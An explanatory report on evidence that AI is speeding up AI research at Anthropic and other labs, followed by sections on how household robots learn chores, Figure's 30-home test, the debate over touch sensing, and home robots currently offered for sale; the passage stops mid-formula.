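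METR and the two economists may disagree less than it seems. METR rules out faster growth in only one input, training compute, and it accepts that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Some spending is also hard to classify. If Anthropic pays for ten times as much computing power to run Claude for its own researchers, an economist could correctly count that as a larger input, and METR could correctly count the resulting progress as a contribution from AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved with the same staff and budget but without AI, which is what you would need to know to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

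The speedup is also hard to attribute entirely to AI because it began in October 2025, when Anthropic's models were much weaker than they are now. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration, and that AI's share grew later. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Mythos. If AI's contribution grew during the year while the overall pace stayed at about 1.9, the other causes must have faded at about the same time. Alternatively, the pace may have risen during the year, and fitting a single straight line hides the rise. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which fits the second possibility.

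The estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR based it partly on ruling out compute and partly on interviews and surveys, which METR describes as consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Taken at face value, the estimate means that Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and is moving at 2 times that pace with it. If the total speed-up is 1.3 times, the same 80% would mean that AI added only 24% to the old pace.

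### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

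In May, METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the survey, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate self-estimates of this kind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details of another Anthropic survey, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

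Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it does not mean that Anthropic is improving its models 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of a researcher's work twelvefold and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours would take 45 (5 for the part AI speeds up and 40 for the rest), so the researcher would work about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast.

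When AI speeds up engineering, overall AI progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, overall progress became only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the staff's work, and staff also need computing power for experiments to improve algorithms, the methods for building and training models. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

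This makes it quite hard to double the overall pace of progress. If larger training runs and data keep contributing at their old pace, algorithmic progress has to be 2.25 times as fast if it makes up 80% of the total, and about 2.7 times as fast if it makes up 60%. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast. On Redwood Research's conversion, Anthropic's staff would have to be getting a little over four times as much done, which is only about a third of what they said in the polls.

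Counts of code are another source of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding tools alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality seems especially doubtful to me as a basis for a firm lower limit, because AI can produce long code as easily as short code.

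Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so their errors affect the result. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without much effect on the pace if the important ones were still waiting for people or chips. It could also speed up every project as an assistant while leading none. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration so far had come from assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

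### A faster pace or a feedback loop

If AI doubles the speed of research and its contribution then stays the same, scores will rise along a steeper straight line rather than keep accelerating. Whether the pace can keep rising depends partly on bottlenecks. METR looked for any that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. A year of scores is also too short a record to show whether the pace can keep rising.

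Zvi takes the findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Todd, who projected from the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that is right, the assumption seems unlikely to hold.

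### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public can therefore see the graph of AECI scores, but has to rely on METR's word for much of the reasoning about causes and bottlenecks. Even full access did not produce a clear answer. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

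McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That concern is reasonable for detailed research methods but less convincing for broad totals, such as the growth in staff or in spending on experiments. An outsider would need those totals to test Imas and Garicano's explanation.

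An earlier case shows how much redaction can matter. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which read a private version, gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

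"Not yet twice as fast" was consistent with those numbers, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

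### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published a different kind of evidence, which is how often AI succeeds at work their own staff gave it. In September 2026 OpenAI released monthly results from January to July, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. In November OpenAI revised its method and extended its series.

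Naam used these charts to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because Naam adjusted for failures caused by ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and broken software tools. For example, if 10% of tasks are impossible, a model that completes 72% of all tasks has completed 80% of the possible ones. Naam says the uncertainty in these adjustments has little effect on his overall conclusions.

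By his calculation, estimates based on the ECI and METR's time horizon are 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of the gap was expected, because METR times people who are generally skilled but may be new to the particular problem, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves the estimates about 3.3 and 4.1 times too long, which is seven or eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

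These short horizons do not rule out a large speed-up from AI, as long as its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a researcher gives AI tasks that would each take an hour by hand. The AI succeeds 60% of the time, and checking its work takes 10 minutes per task. On average the researcher spends 34 minutes per task, 10 on checking and 24 on redoing the failures, and so works almost 1.8 times as fast.

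Naam's claim about growth is a more direct challenge. He says the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, rapid gains on benchmarks are not carrying over fully to research. But researchers tend to give models vaguer and harder work as the models improve, so a half-hour task in October may have been harder than one in June. The success rate could then stay flat while the models get better. The data also cover only five months at one company, so we can't infer from them what happened at others.

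METR's later work on public models supports part of each view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has not released success rates on its staff's tasks in as much detail as OpenAI has. Monthly rates from before and after October 2025, for tasks of equal difficulty, would show whether Anthropic's doubled pace on benchmarks extends to everyday research. When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

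## How robots learn household tasks, and how often they succeed

Robots can now do a few chores in homes where nobody trained or adjusted them beforehand. In September 2026 the American robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robot had completed 56% of the chores it attempted in 30 such homes. In 2023 the best-known results were for much shorter actions, such as picking up a named object. That is clear progress, but nobody has tested robots on the same household tasks every year since 2023, so we can't measure whether progress has sped up as it has on tests of mathematics and programming.

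### From demonstrations to movements

Most household robots learn chores by imitation. A person does the chore, a computer records it, and training adjusts the robot's policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. In the simplest version, training looks for the policy that has the smallest error across every recorded moment:

error = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

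This version can fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the people in the recordings reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the cup. Newer policies learn the range of movements people make in a situation and then pick one.

Teleoperation gives the most exact recordings, because the robot's own motors and cameras capture everything, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. Even tasks that look simple can require thousands of demonstrations. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots could do by February 2026, reports that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace shoes with 70% success. For a messier version of the task, it used 3,000 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded only 40% of the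 time.

People can also record demonstrations without a robot, using gloves with sensors or a hand-held gripper. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose robot model, researchers collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device.

Ordinary video is even cheaper to collect. Figure gathers film of everyday life through a phone app and wearable cameras, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. More than 86,000 people take part each week, and together they add about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. That is roughly four hours a week from each person. At that rate, Figure needs about five hours to gather as many hours of data as the RDT2 researchers did.

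A video of a person doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same thing, so software has to estimate how the person's hands and body moved, then translate this for a machine with different proportions. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to walk through cluttered homes to a named place using only first-person video, with no robot demonstrations. Walking to a named place is probably one of the easier things to learn this way, because the robot doesn't have to grip anything with the right force.

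The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Developers often start with a model that has already learned from web images and text to connect words with objects, such as "mug" with a picture of a mug. They then train it on a broad range of robot data, and finally on the particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with policies built for one task each, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. According to Rivière and Denain, the broadly trained model did at least as well as the single-task policies on nearly every task.

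Large networks are too slow to control a moving hand, so developers split the work between networks. In Figure's *Helix*, a larger network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, which adds a third network for balance and whole-body movement. Figure trained this third network using over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and trial and error in simulation. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

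Many policies also predict a short sequence of movements at a time. Suppose a robot needs 50 commands a second. If the policy chooses each command separately, it makes 500 choices in ten seconds, and small errors can carry the robot into positions that never appeared in the demonstrations. If it plans one second at a time, it makes only ten choices, so there are fewer chances for errors to build up. However, the robot reacts more slowly when something slips in the middle of a sequence.

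Imitation also gives robots few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the skilled people in the recordings rarely make any. Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which AI companies also use to train reasoning models. The robot learns from its own attempts, which a person or a program scores. ByteDance's GR-RL, trained partly this way, threads laces through the eyelets of a shoe in 83% of attempts, though it takes about five times as long as a person. Training on a real robot is slow, because the robot has to physically carry out each attempt and somebody usually has to put the objects back afterward.

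### From single actions to unseen homes

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, made vision-language-action models widely known. It represented the robot's movements as strings of numbers, in the same format as words, so one network could learn from both web pages and robot recordings. In situations its robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous model, RT-1. The tasks were short, such as picking up an object or moving it next to another.

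Mobile ALOHA, which Stanford researchers presented in January 2024, did longer chores. It had two arms on a wheeled base, and a person taught it by standing behind it and moving the whole machine. After training on about 50 demonstrations of each chore, plus older recordings from arms fixed to a table, the robot could wipe up spilled wine, put pots in a cabinet and call an elevator. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on several of these chores when tested in the places where it had learned them.

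In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes it had not been trained in. To measure which training data mattered, the company also trained versions of the model with one kind of data left out. It recorded how often the robot followed the instruction and how often it succeeded, both in trials that resembled the training data and in trials that did not.

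| Data used in training | Followed the instruction, familiar cases | Succeeded, familiar cases | Followed the instruction, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| No data from the company's earlier mix of robots | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| No data from fixed robots placed in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference in familiar cases but added 14 percentage points in unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that it teaches the robot what things are. Recordings from many other homes helped far more. The robots in the test supplied only about 400 hours of the training data, so most of π0.5's ability to cope with new homes came from data recorded on other machines. The full model followed instructions more often in unfamiliar cases than in familiar ones, so the two sets of trials probably weren't equally hard,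 and comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

Rivière and Denain add that π0.5 learned from about 104 homes and performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, but it often failed on its first try. Physical Intelligence's robots succeed 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. They averaged about 52% success on the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult tasks that includes turning a key in a lock. The company had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of those tasks.

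One of the company's later models, π*0.6 from November 2025, used reinforcement learning and human corrections, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Another, π0.7, is meant to work on a wider range of robots and instructions, including multi-stage jobs with kitchen appliances in places that were not in its training data. The company says π0.7 can make a robot fold laundry without any recordings of that robot doing so. If this is true, a firm that changes its robot's arms would not have to start collecting data again.

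Google DeepMind has published less about whole chores. A robot running its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model, from September 2025, plugged cables into the front of a computer and kept working when people disturbed it. Neither result includes a success rate for housework in a home new to the robot.

Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks on a five-step scale that runs from early research to commercial production. None had reached the fourth step, a pilot in real use.

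| Task | Stage in February 2026 | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Robots fold new items in a new home, and fold towels for businesses |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | π0.5 puts things away and makes beds in unseen homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none cleans a whole kitchen |
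| Take out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | No robot has lifted a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Robots spill water and pour it on leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat and make sandwiches, but cannot learn new recipes from a few examples |

Their judgment is independent of the robot makers, but the evidence is mostly the companies' own figures and films. In Figure's dishwasher video, for example, the robot carried out 61 actions in four minutes without help, but The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. Even if each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 61 only about 54% of the time. In February, Rivière and Denain also found no sign that Figure's robots could do their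 chores in new places.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model that addressed both of those gaps. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. In 140 attempts at each chore, the robot made the bed 94 times, folded the towels 87 times and tidied the living room 56 times, succeeding in 237 of 420 attempts overall, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

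The rules were strict. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes them in detail:

- The robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, in at most a minute per toy.
- It had to fold each towel so that the four corners came within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes per towel.
- It had to pull the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, in at most a minute per pillow and per side.

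Figure counted partly finished chores as failures, along with any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety. Before the test, it set these rules and chose the toys, towels and bedding, checking that none of them appeared in the data used to teach the chores. It used one fixed version of the policy for each chore. The scorers did not know which policy they were watching.

Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, which here means that only the homes and objects were new to the robot. It had already trained on all three chores, using data from other places, and could not have done a different chore, such as cleaning the bath, on request.

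Figure reported this result itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that it has had no independent peer review. The company chose the homes and the chores, and 极客公园's reporter thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show homes. But Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage, and a company trying mainly to impress would probably not have chosen a scoring rule under which its robot failed 183 times.

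The margin of error on the 56% figure would be about 5 percentage points either way if all attempts were independent. It is wider because the robot made about 14 attempts in each home, and attempts in the same home are likely to succeed or fail together. Results from thirty Bay Area rentals are also weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a crowded apartment with children and pets.

Figure also ran the test with a second policy that had the same design and the same data on the three chores, but no general pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behavior. This policy succeeded in 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). Since the pretraining was the only difference, the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot something it can use in unseen homes.

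The result is weaker evidence that Figure's method beats everyone else's. The policy that scored 9% started from random numbers, while most rival policies, and Figure's own Helix 02, start from a model already trained on pictures and text. A policy that started from such a model might have scored well above 9% in the same homes. Infobae also reports that no test chore makes up more than 1.90% of Index, and concludes that the result doesn't depend on an unusually large number of examples of those chores. But at the current rate of 50,000 hours a day, Figure could be gathering up to 950 hours of film of a single test chore every day.

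Two competitors criticized the result within days. Tony Zhao helped create ALOHA and now runs the home robot company Sunday Robotics. According to 极客公园, he objected that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, the ability to cope with new places and things. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, said the 44% failure rate proves that imitation learning does not generalize at all.

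Zhao's objection is correct but limited, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow. Testing whether a robot generalizes requires comparing its success in new homes with its success in familiar ones. If it fails just as often in familiar homes, unfamiliarity is not the main cause of its failures. In a similar comparison on one task, Figure found that Helix 2.5 in unseen homes matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy trained where it was tested, with half as much task data. That comparison lacks a test of Helix 2.5 in a home where it has trained.

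Sunday Robotics reports a much higher success rate for its own ACT-2 model, which folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Part of the gap comes from how the companies count success, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row to succeed once. If each item is an independent attempt, Figure's 62% success rate for four towels means about 89% for one, and Sunday's 99.1% for one garment means about 96% for four. The difference is still large, but the companies used different robots and items, and each set its own rules.

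Figure then trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the next movement by a regular amount. Before training the largest model, Figure used the smaller runs to forecast its error. The forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total change in error. Language model developers have relied on similar scaling laws to decide how much to spend on training.

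But a smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that a robot will complete more tasks. A policy can match human movements closely on average and still let go of a towel at the wrong moment. The test in real homes compared only two policies, one with Index and one without it, so it doesn't show how another doubling of data would change the 56% figure. The experiment also varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show how larger models would perform.

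### Do the results form a trend?

The success rates in this section are 62% for RT-2 in 2023, over 80% on several Mobile ALOHA chores in 2024, 83% for π0.5 in 2025 and 56% for Helix 2.5 in 2026. They don't show that robots got better and then worse, because the tasks became longer, the places less familiar and the scoring stricter. Figure trained the policies that scored 9% and 56% for the same experiment, so that rise isn't a trend either, although several headlines made it sound like one.

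The comparison between Helix 02 and Helix 2.5 comes closer to showing change over time, but it covers only one task and two models. Detecting acceleration requires at least three dated results on the same task.

Nobody has such a series for real homes, for practical reasons. Researchers can run a new test on a 2023 language model in an afternoon. To retest a 2023 robot, they need a working machine, access to its policy, the same towels, and a room they can return to the same state hundreds of times. Companies also replace their robots every year or two, and most don't let outsiders test them. Each company picks the chores its robot does best, and companies define success differently. One counts a partly tidied room as a success, while another requires every toy to be put away.

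Simulation avoids most of these problems, and some simulated tests stay fixed. A popular one is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023. Kim and colleagues reported a 76.5% success rate on it for their OpenVLA model in 2024 and 97.1% for an improved version in 2025. This gain may overstate progress, because the robots train on the same tasks that they face in the test. A score of 97% also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

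The BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers ran in 2025, is much harder. Teams received 10,000 demonstrations of 50 full-length household activities in simulated homes. The winning entry, which built on π0.5, scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The same kind of model can score 97% or 26%, depending on how long the tasks are. BEHAVIOR results could be the start of a good series for tracking progress if the organizers kept the tasks unchanged for several years, though simulated towels and water don't behave quite like real ones.

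RoboArena, a 2025 project at seven universities, compared policies on real robots without needing identical rooms. Evaluators ran two policies on the same task, without knowing which was which, and recorded the better one. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies, much as games produce chess ratings. The method could in principle link new models to old ones and measure progress over the years, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, if evaluators kept including the old policies in the comparisons.

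METR's July 2025 comparison of fields is the nearest thing to a common scale. METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks besides its own software tasks. Most covered mathematics, science or computer work, but RLBench consists of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and another benchmark used data on Tesla's driving software. In its announcement, quoted in the blog post *jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025), METR said that the rates of improvement were generally similar but that the horizons differed by a factor of more than 100.

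Tesla's driving software is one exception to "generally similar". METR's full post put it at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months, while software and reasoning tasks doubled every two to six months. If robots' horizon for housework is 100 times shorter than the horizon for software, robots would reach today's software level in a little over two years at one doubling every four months. At the pace of Tesla's software, it would take eleven years. We can't tell from this comparison which pace applies to household robots.

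RLBench doesn't help much, because its tasks are simulated and the leading systems usually train on them. METR also had to estimate how long people would take on some of the nine benchmarks. A bigger problem is that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard physical work is for a robot. Picking up a wet glass takes a person a second but is hard for a robot, while folding a hundred napkins takes a person far longer but only repeats one easy task.

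A robot from DYNA Robotics, which makes folding robots for businesses, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success, at about 60% of human speed. At that success rate, it has a 50% chance of folding 115 napkins in a row, which would take a person about two hours by the company's speed estimate. You could therefore give the robot a time horizon of two hours, although it couldn't make a bed. But if each napkin counts as a separate task, the longest task it has been shown to do takes a person about a minute.

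The same problem affects office work. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed little more than 40% of them, while similar systems could search texts that would take a person days to read. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that time horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so its software trend should not be used to predict when robots will be able to do housework.

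### The argument about touch

Some roboticists doubt that the present method will ever teach robots to use their hands skillfully, however much data companies collect. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made this case in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025).

Brooks argues that robots will not gain human dexterity from more training data that leaves out touch. Video of people doing chores records none of what their fingers feel, and neither does most teleoperation. When machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he argues, engineers had the right signal to learn from and had worked out beforehand how to prepare it. For the hand, the right signal includes touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In one experiment he cites, a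 person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although her eyes and muscles worked normally.

The facts about the hand are hard to dispute, but the conclusion drawn from them is less certain, because a robot might get the same information in another way. For example, a camera in the palm can show a towel starting to slip. A robot with touch sensors could also learn roughly how to do a task from video, then learn how much pressure to apply by practicing.

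The Figure 03 robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, and Helix 02 uses both. Figure says these let its robots do jobs they could not do before, such as taking out a single pill. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles goods in warehouses, also has force sensors and can pick up a packet of candy at close to human speed without crushing it. Vulcan is one of the few robots with such skills in commercial use. This supports Brooks's view that touch is valuable, but it also shows that engineers can give robots some sense of touch.

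In other results, robots seem to manage without touch sensing. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock, which the person who devised the Robot Olympics called especially hard "without any force sensing". But it took about five times as long as a person would, and the company has not shown it working with other locks. That slowness is roughly what Brooks's argument would lead you to expect, since the numbed person in his example could still light the match, but slowly.

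Helix 2.5 is the most direct challenge to Brooks, because Index is the kind of data he objects to and it made the robot about six times as successful. So video can teach robots something useful about physical work. Brooks's claim is narrower, though, and Figure's three chores hardly test it, because none of them resembles doing up a small button or finding a coin in a pocket. A fold can be an inch off, and a firm grip doesn't damage a pillow. Living rooms had the lowest success rate, probably because the robot had to pick up more than a dozen things in a row.

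If Brooks is right, training data will also cost more. Companies can collect 50,000 hours of video a day because people already carry cameras, but touch data has to come from robots or from gloves with pressure sensors, and each hour costs far more. An experiment could show how much touch data robots need. Researchers would train two versions of the same policy, one with the fingertip sensors on and one with them off, then run each version in half the trials, using buttons, keys and wet glasses in homes where the robot had not been trained.

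## What home robots on sale can do

In December 2026 a household can order a humanoid robot, but delivery isn't guaranteed. The best-known model, NEO, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Its maker, 1X, has taken thousands of preorders, but there is no confirmed count of customers who have one at home. A 1X employee can control NEO remotely for chores it can't do by itself. Many homes are already cleaned by machines that work on their own, such as robot vacuums, but these are much simpler.

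### Has NEO reached customers?

1X opened preorders for its NEO robot on October 28, 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised "priority delivery in 2026" to customers who paid the full $20,000. Subscribers would get their robots later, and deliveries outside the United States would mostly start in 2027.

1X promises much less in its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated the same day as the announcement. The deposit buys a place on a waitlist, and 1X does not promise when an invitation to buy will arrive. Customers can get their deposit back until 14 days after the invitation. 1X can cancel a preorder at any time for any reason, and it can change the price until it accepts an order. It describes its published performance figures as a general illustration, not a warranty.

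1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a company post from April 30, reports that customers reserved 10,000 robots, a year's planned production, in five days. Each reservation took a $200 deposit, which is 1% of the $20,000 full price. The reservations are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how many customers will complete the purchase.

In the same post, 1X said that some customers would get a NEO in 2026 and others later, and that its staff were getting the first robots off the line to test at home. It had made 17,000 motors since production began at its factory in Hayward, California. NEO has 75 powered joint movements, 44 of them in its hands. If each one needs its own motor, 17,000 motors are enough for about 230 robots, or about 550 if that total leaves out the hand motors. So 1X had probably made a few hundred robots at most by the end of April, although it put the factory's capacity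 at 10,000 a year.

Later reports don't settle whether any have reached customers. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) said in its headline that humanoids had finally arrived in apartments, and described NEO as already on sale, but a company can sell a robot long before delivering it. In November, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a detailed Czech account of the robot, said deliveries to the first American customers were still to come. 1X may have delivered some robots since then, but there is no reliable number.

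### What NEO does alone

1X says NEO will open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. It calls this "basic autonomy" and expects software updates to add more. The launch announcement also mentions folding laundry, organizing shelves and tidying rooms. But 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives "Laundry" as its example of a chore for Expert Mode, the company's remote-control service, so a person may be controlling the robot remotely when it folds clothes.

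Some of the easier jobs don't need a humanoid. A smart switch can turn off the lights. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control devices around the house.

To use Expert Mode, the owner schedules a session and approves the expert's connection by voice or through an app. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls it with a virtual-reality headset. Lights around the robot's ears change color while someone is connected. 1X uses the session to train NEO, so the robot should need less help with a similar chore next time. Owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere, with a phone and a headset. Cooking is off limits at first, according to SMARTmania.

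1X has a strong financial reason to reduce this remote help. If an expert costs the company $25 an hour, 20 hours of sessions a month, or about 40 minutes a day, would use up a customer's entire $499 monthly subscription. At these prices, 1X can't make money by having people do most of the housework remotely.

In January 2026 the company introduced the 1X World Model to take over some of the experts' work. Given an instruction, the model generates a short video of the robot doing the task, then converts the video into movements. 1X has shown NEO using it to iron a shirt, scrub a plate and water a plant. Pouring is still difficult, and the model needs 12 seconds of computing to plan 5 seconds of movement. If the robot has to stand still while it plans, a chore with 10 minutes of movement will take 34 minutes.

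### Other robots for the home

The other general-purpose robots are at an equally early stage. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, plans to charge $20,000 for Voxel, a robot about three and a half feet tall. The company says Voxel will tidy a home to a preset standard, fetch named objects, tend plants and help find lost things, which requires a camera and memory but no hands. Understanding Robots' *This startup thinks home robots need a personality* reports that the launch event focused on Voxel's character, which former Pixar animators helped design, and that the company has shown the robot doing little or no useful work.

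In China, the carmaker Xpeng plans to use its Iron humanoid as an assistant in its own stores in early 2027, before it considers homes. The company expects the robot to cost about as much as its average car. Its cars sell for about $18,000 to $46,500, but TechRadar's *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* gives the low end of that range as the robot's likely price.

Weave Robotics and Sunday Robotics, both in California, have started with narrower jobs or smaller trials. Weave's Isaac 0 stays in one place and folds laundry. Sunday's Memo moves on wheels, so it doesn't have to balance on two legs. The table compares these robots with a robot vacuum, using the makers' own terms and plans.

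| Robot | Price | Deliveries to homes | What it does alone | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000 or $499 a month | No confirmed customer count | Opens doors, fetches things, turns off lights, according to 1X | Remote experts handle unfamiliar chores |
| Weave Isaac 0 | $7,999 or $450 a month at launch | Offered in the San Francisco Bay Area from February 2026; no confirmed count | Folds common types of clothing | Remote staff correct it when it gets stuck |
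| Sunday Memo | None announced at its unveiling | Trial in 50 homes planned for late 2026 | Folds garments in company tests | Not clear for home use |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 | Not yet delivered at its launch event | Four promised jobs, not yet demonstrated | Not clear |
| Xpeng Iron | About the price of an Xpeng car | None; stores come first | No housework shown at its debut | Not clear |
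| Robot vacuum | A small fraction of NEO's price | Common for years | Vacuums floors | Owners clear the floor and maintain the machine |

Shipment figures can make the market for home robots look much bigger than it is. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). More than 95% came from Chinese companies, and 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centers that collect training data. That leaves fewer than 8,000 for all other uses, and there is no sign that most of those went to homes.

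### From one chore to a day's housework

Even a robot that does most chores correctly will often fail to get through a list of them. If it succeeds at each chore with probability *p*, and each result is independent of the others, its chance of completing all *n* chores is:

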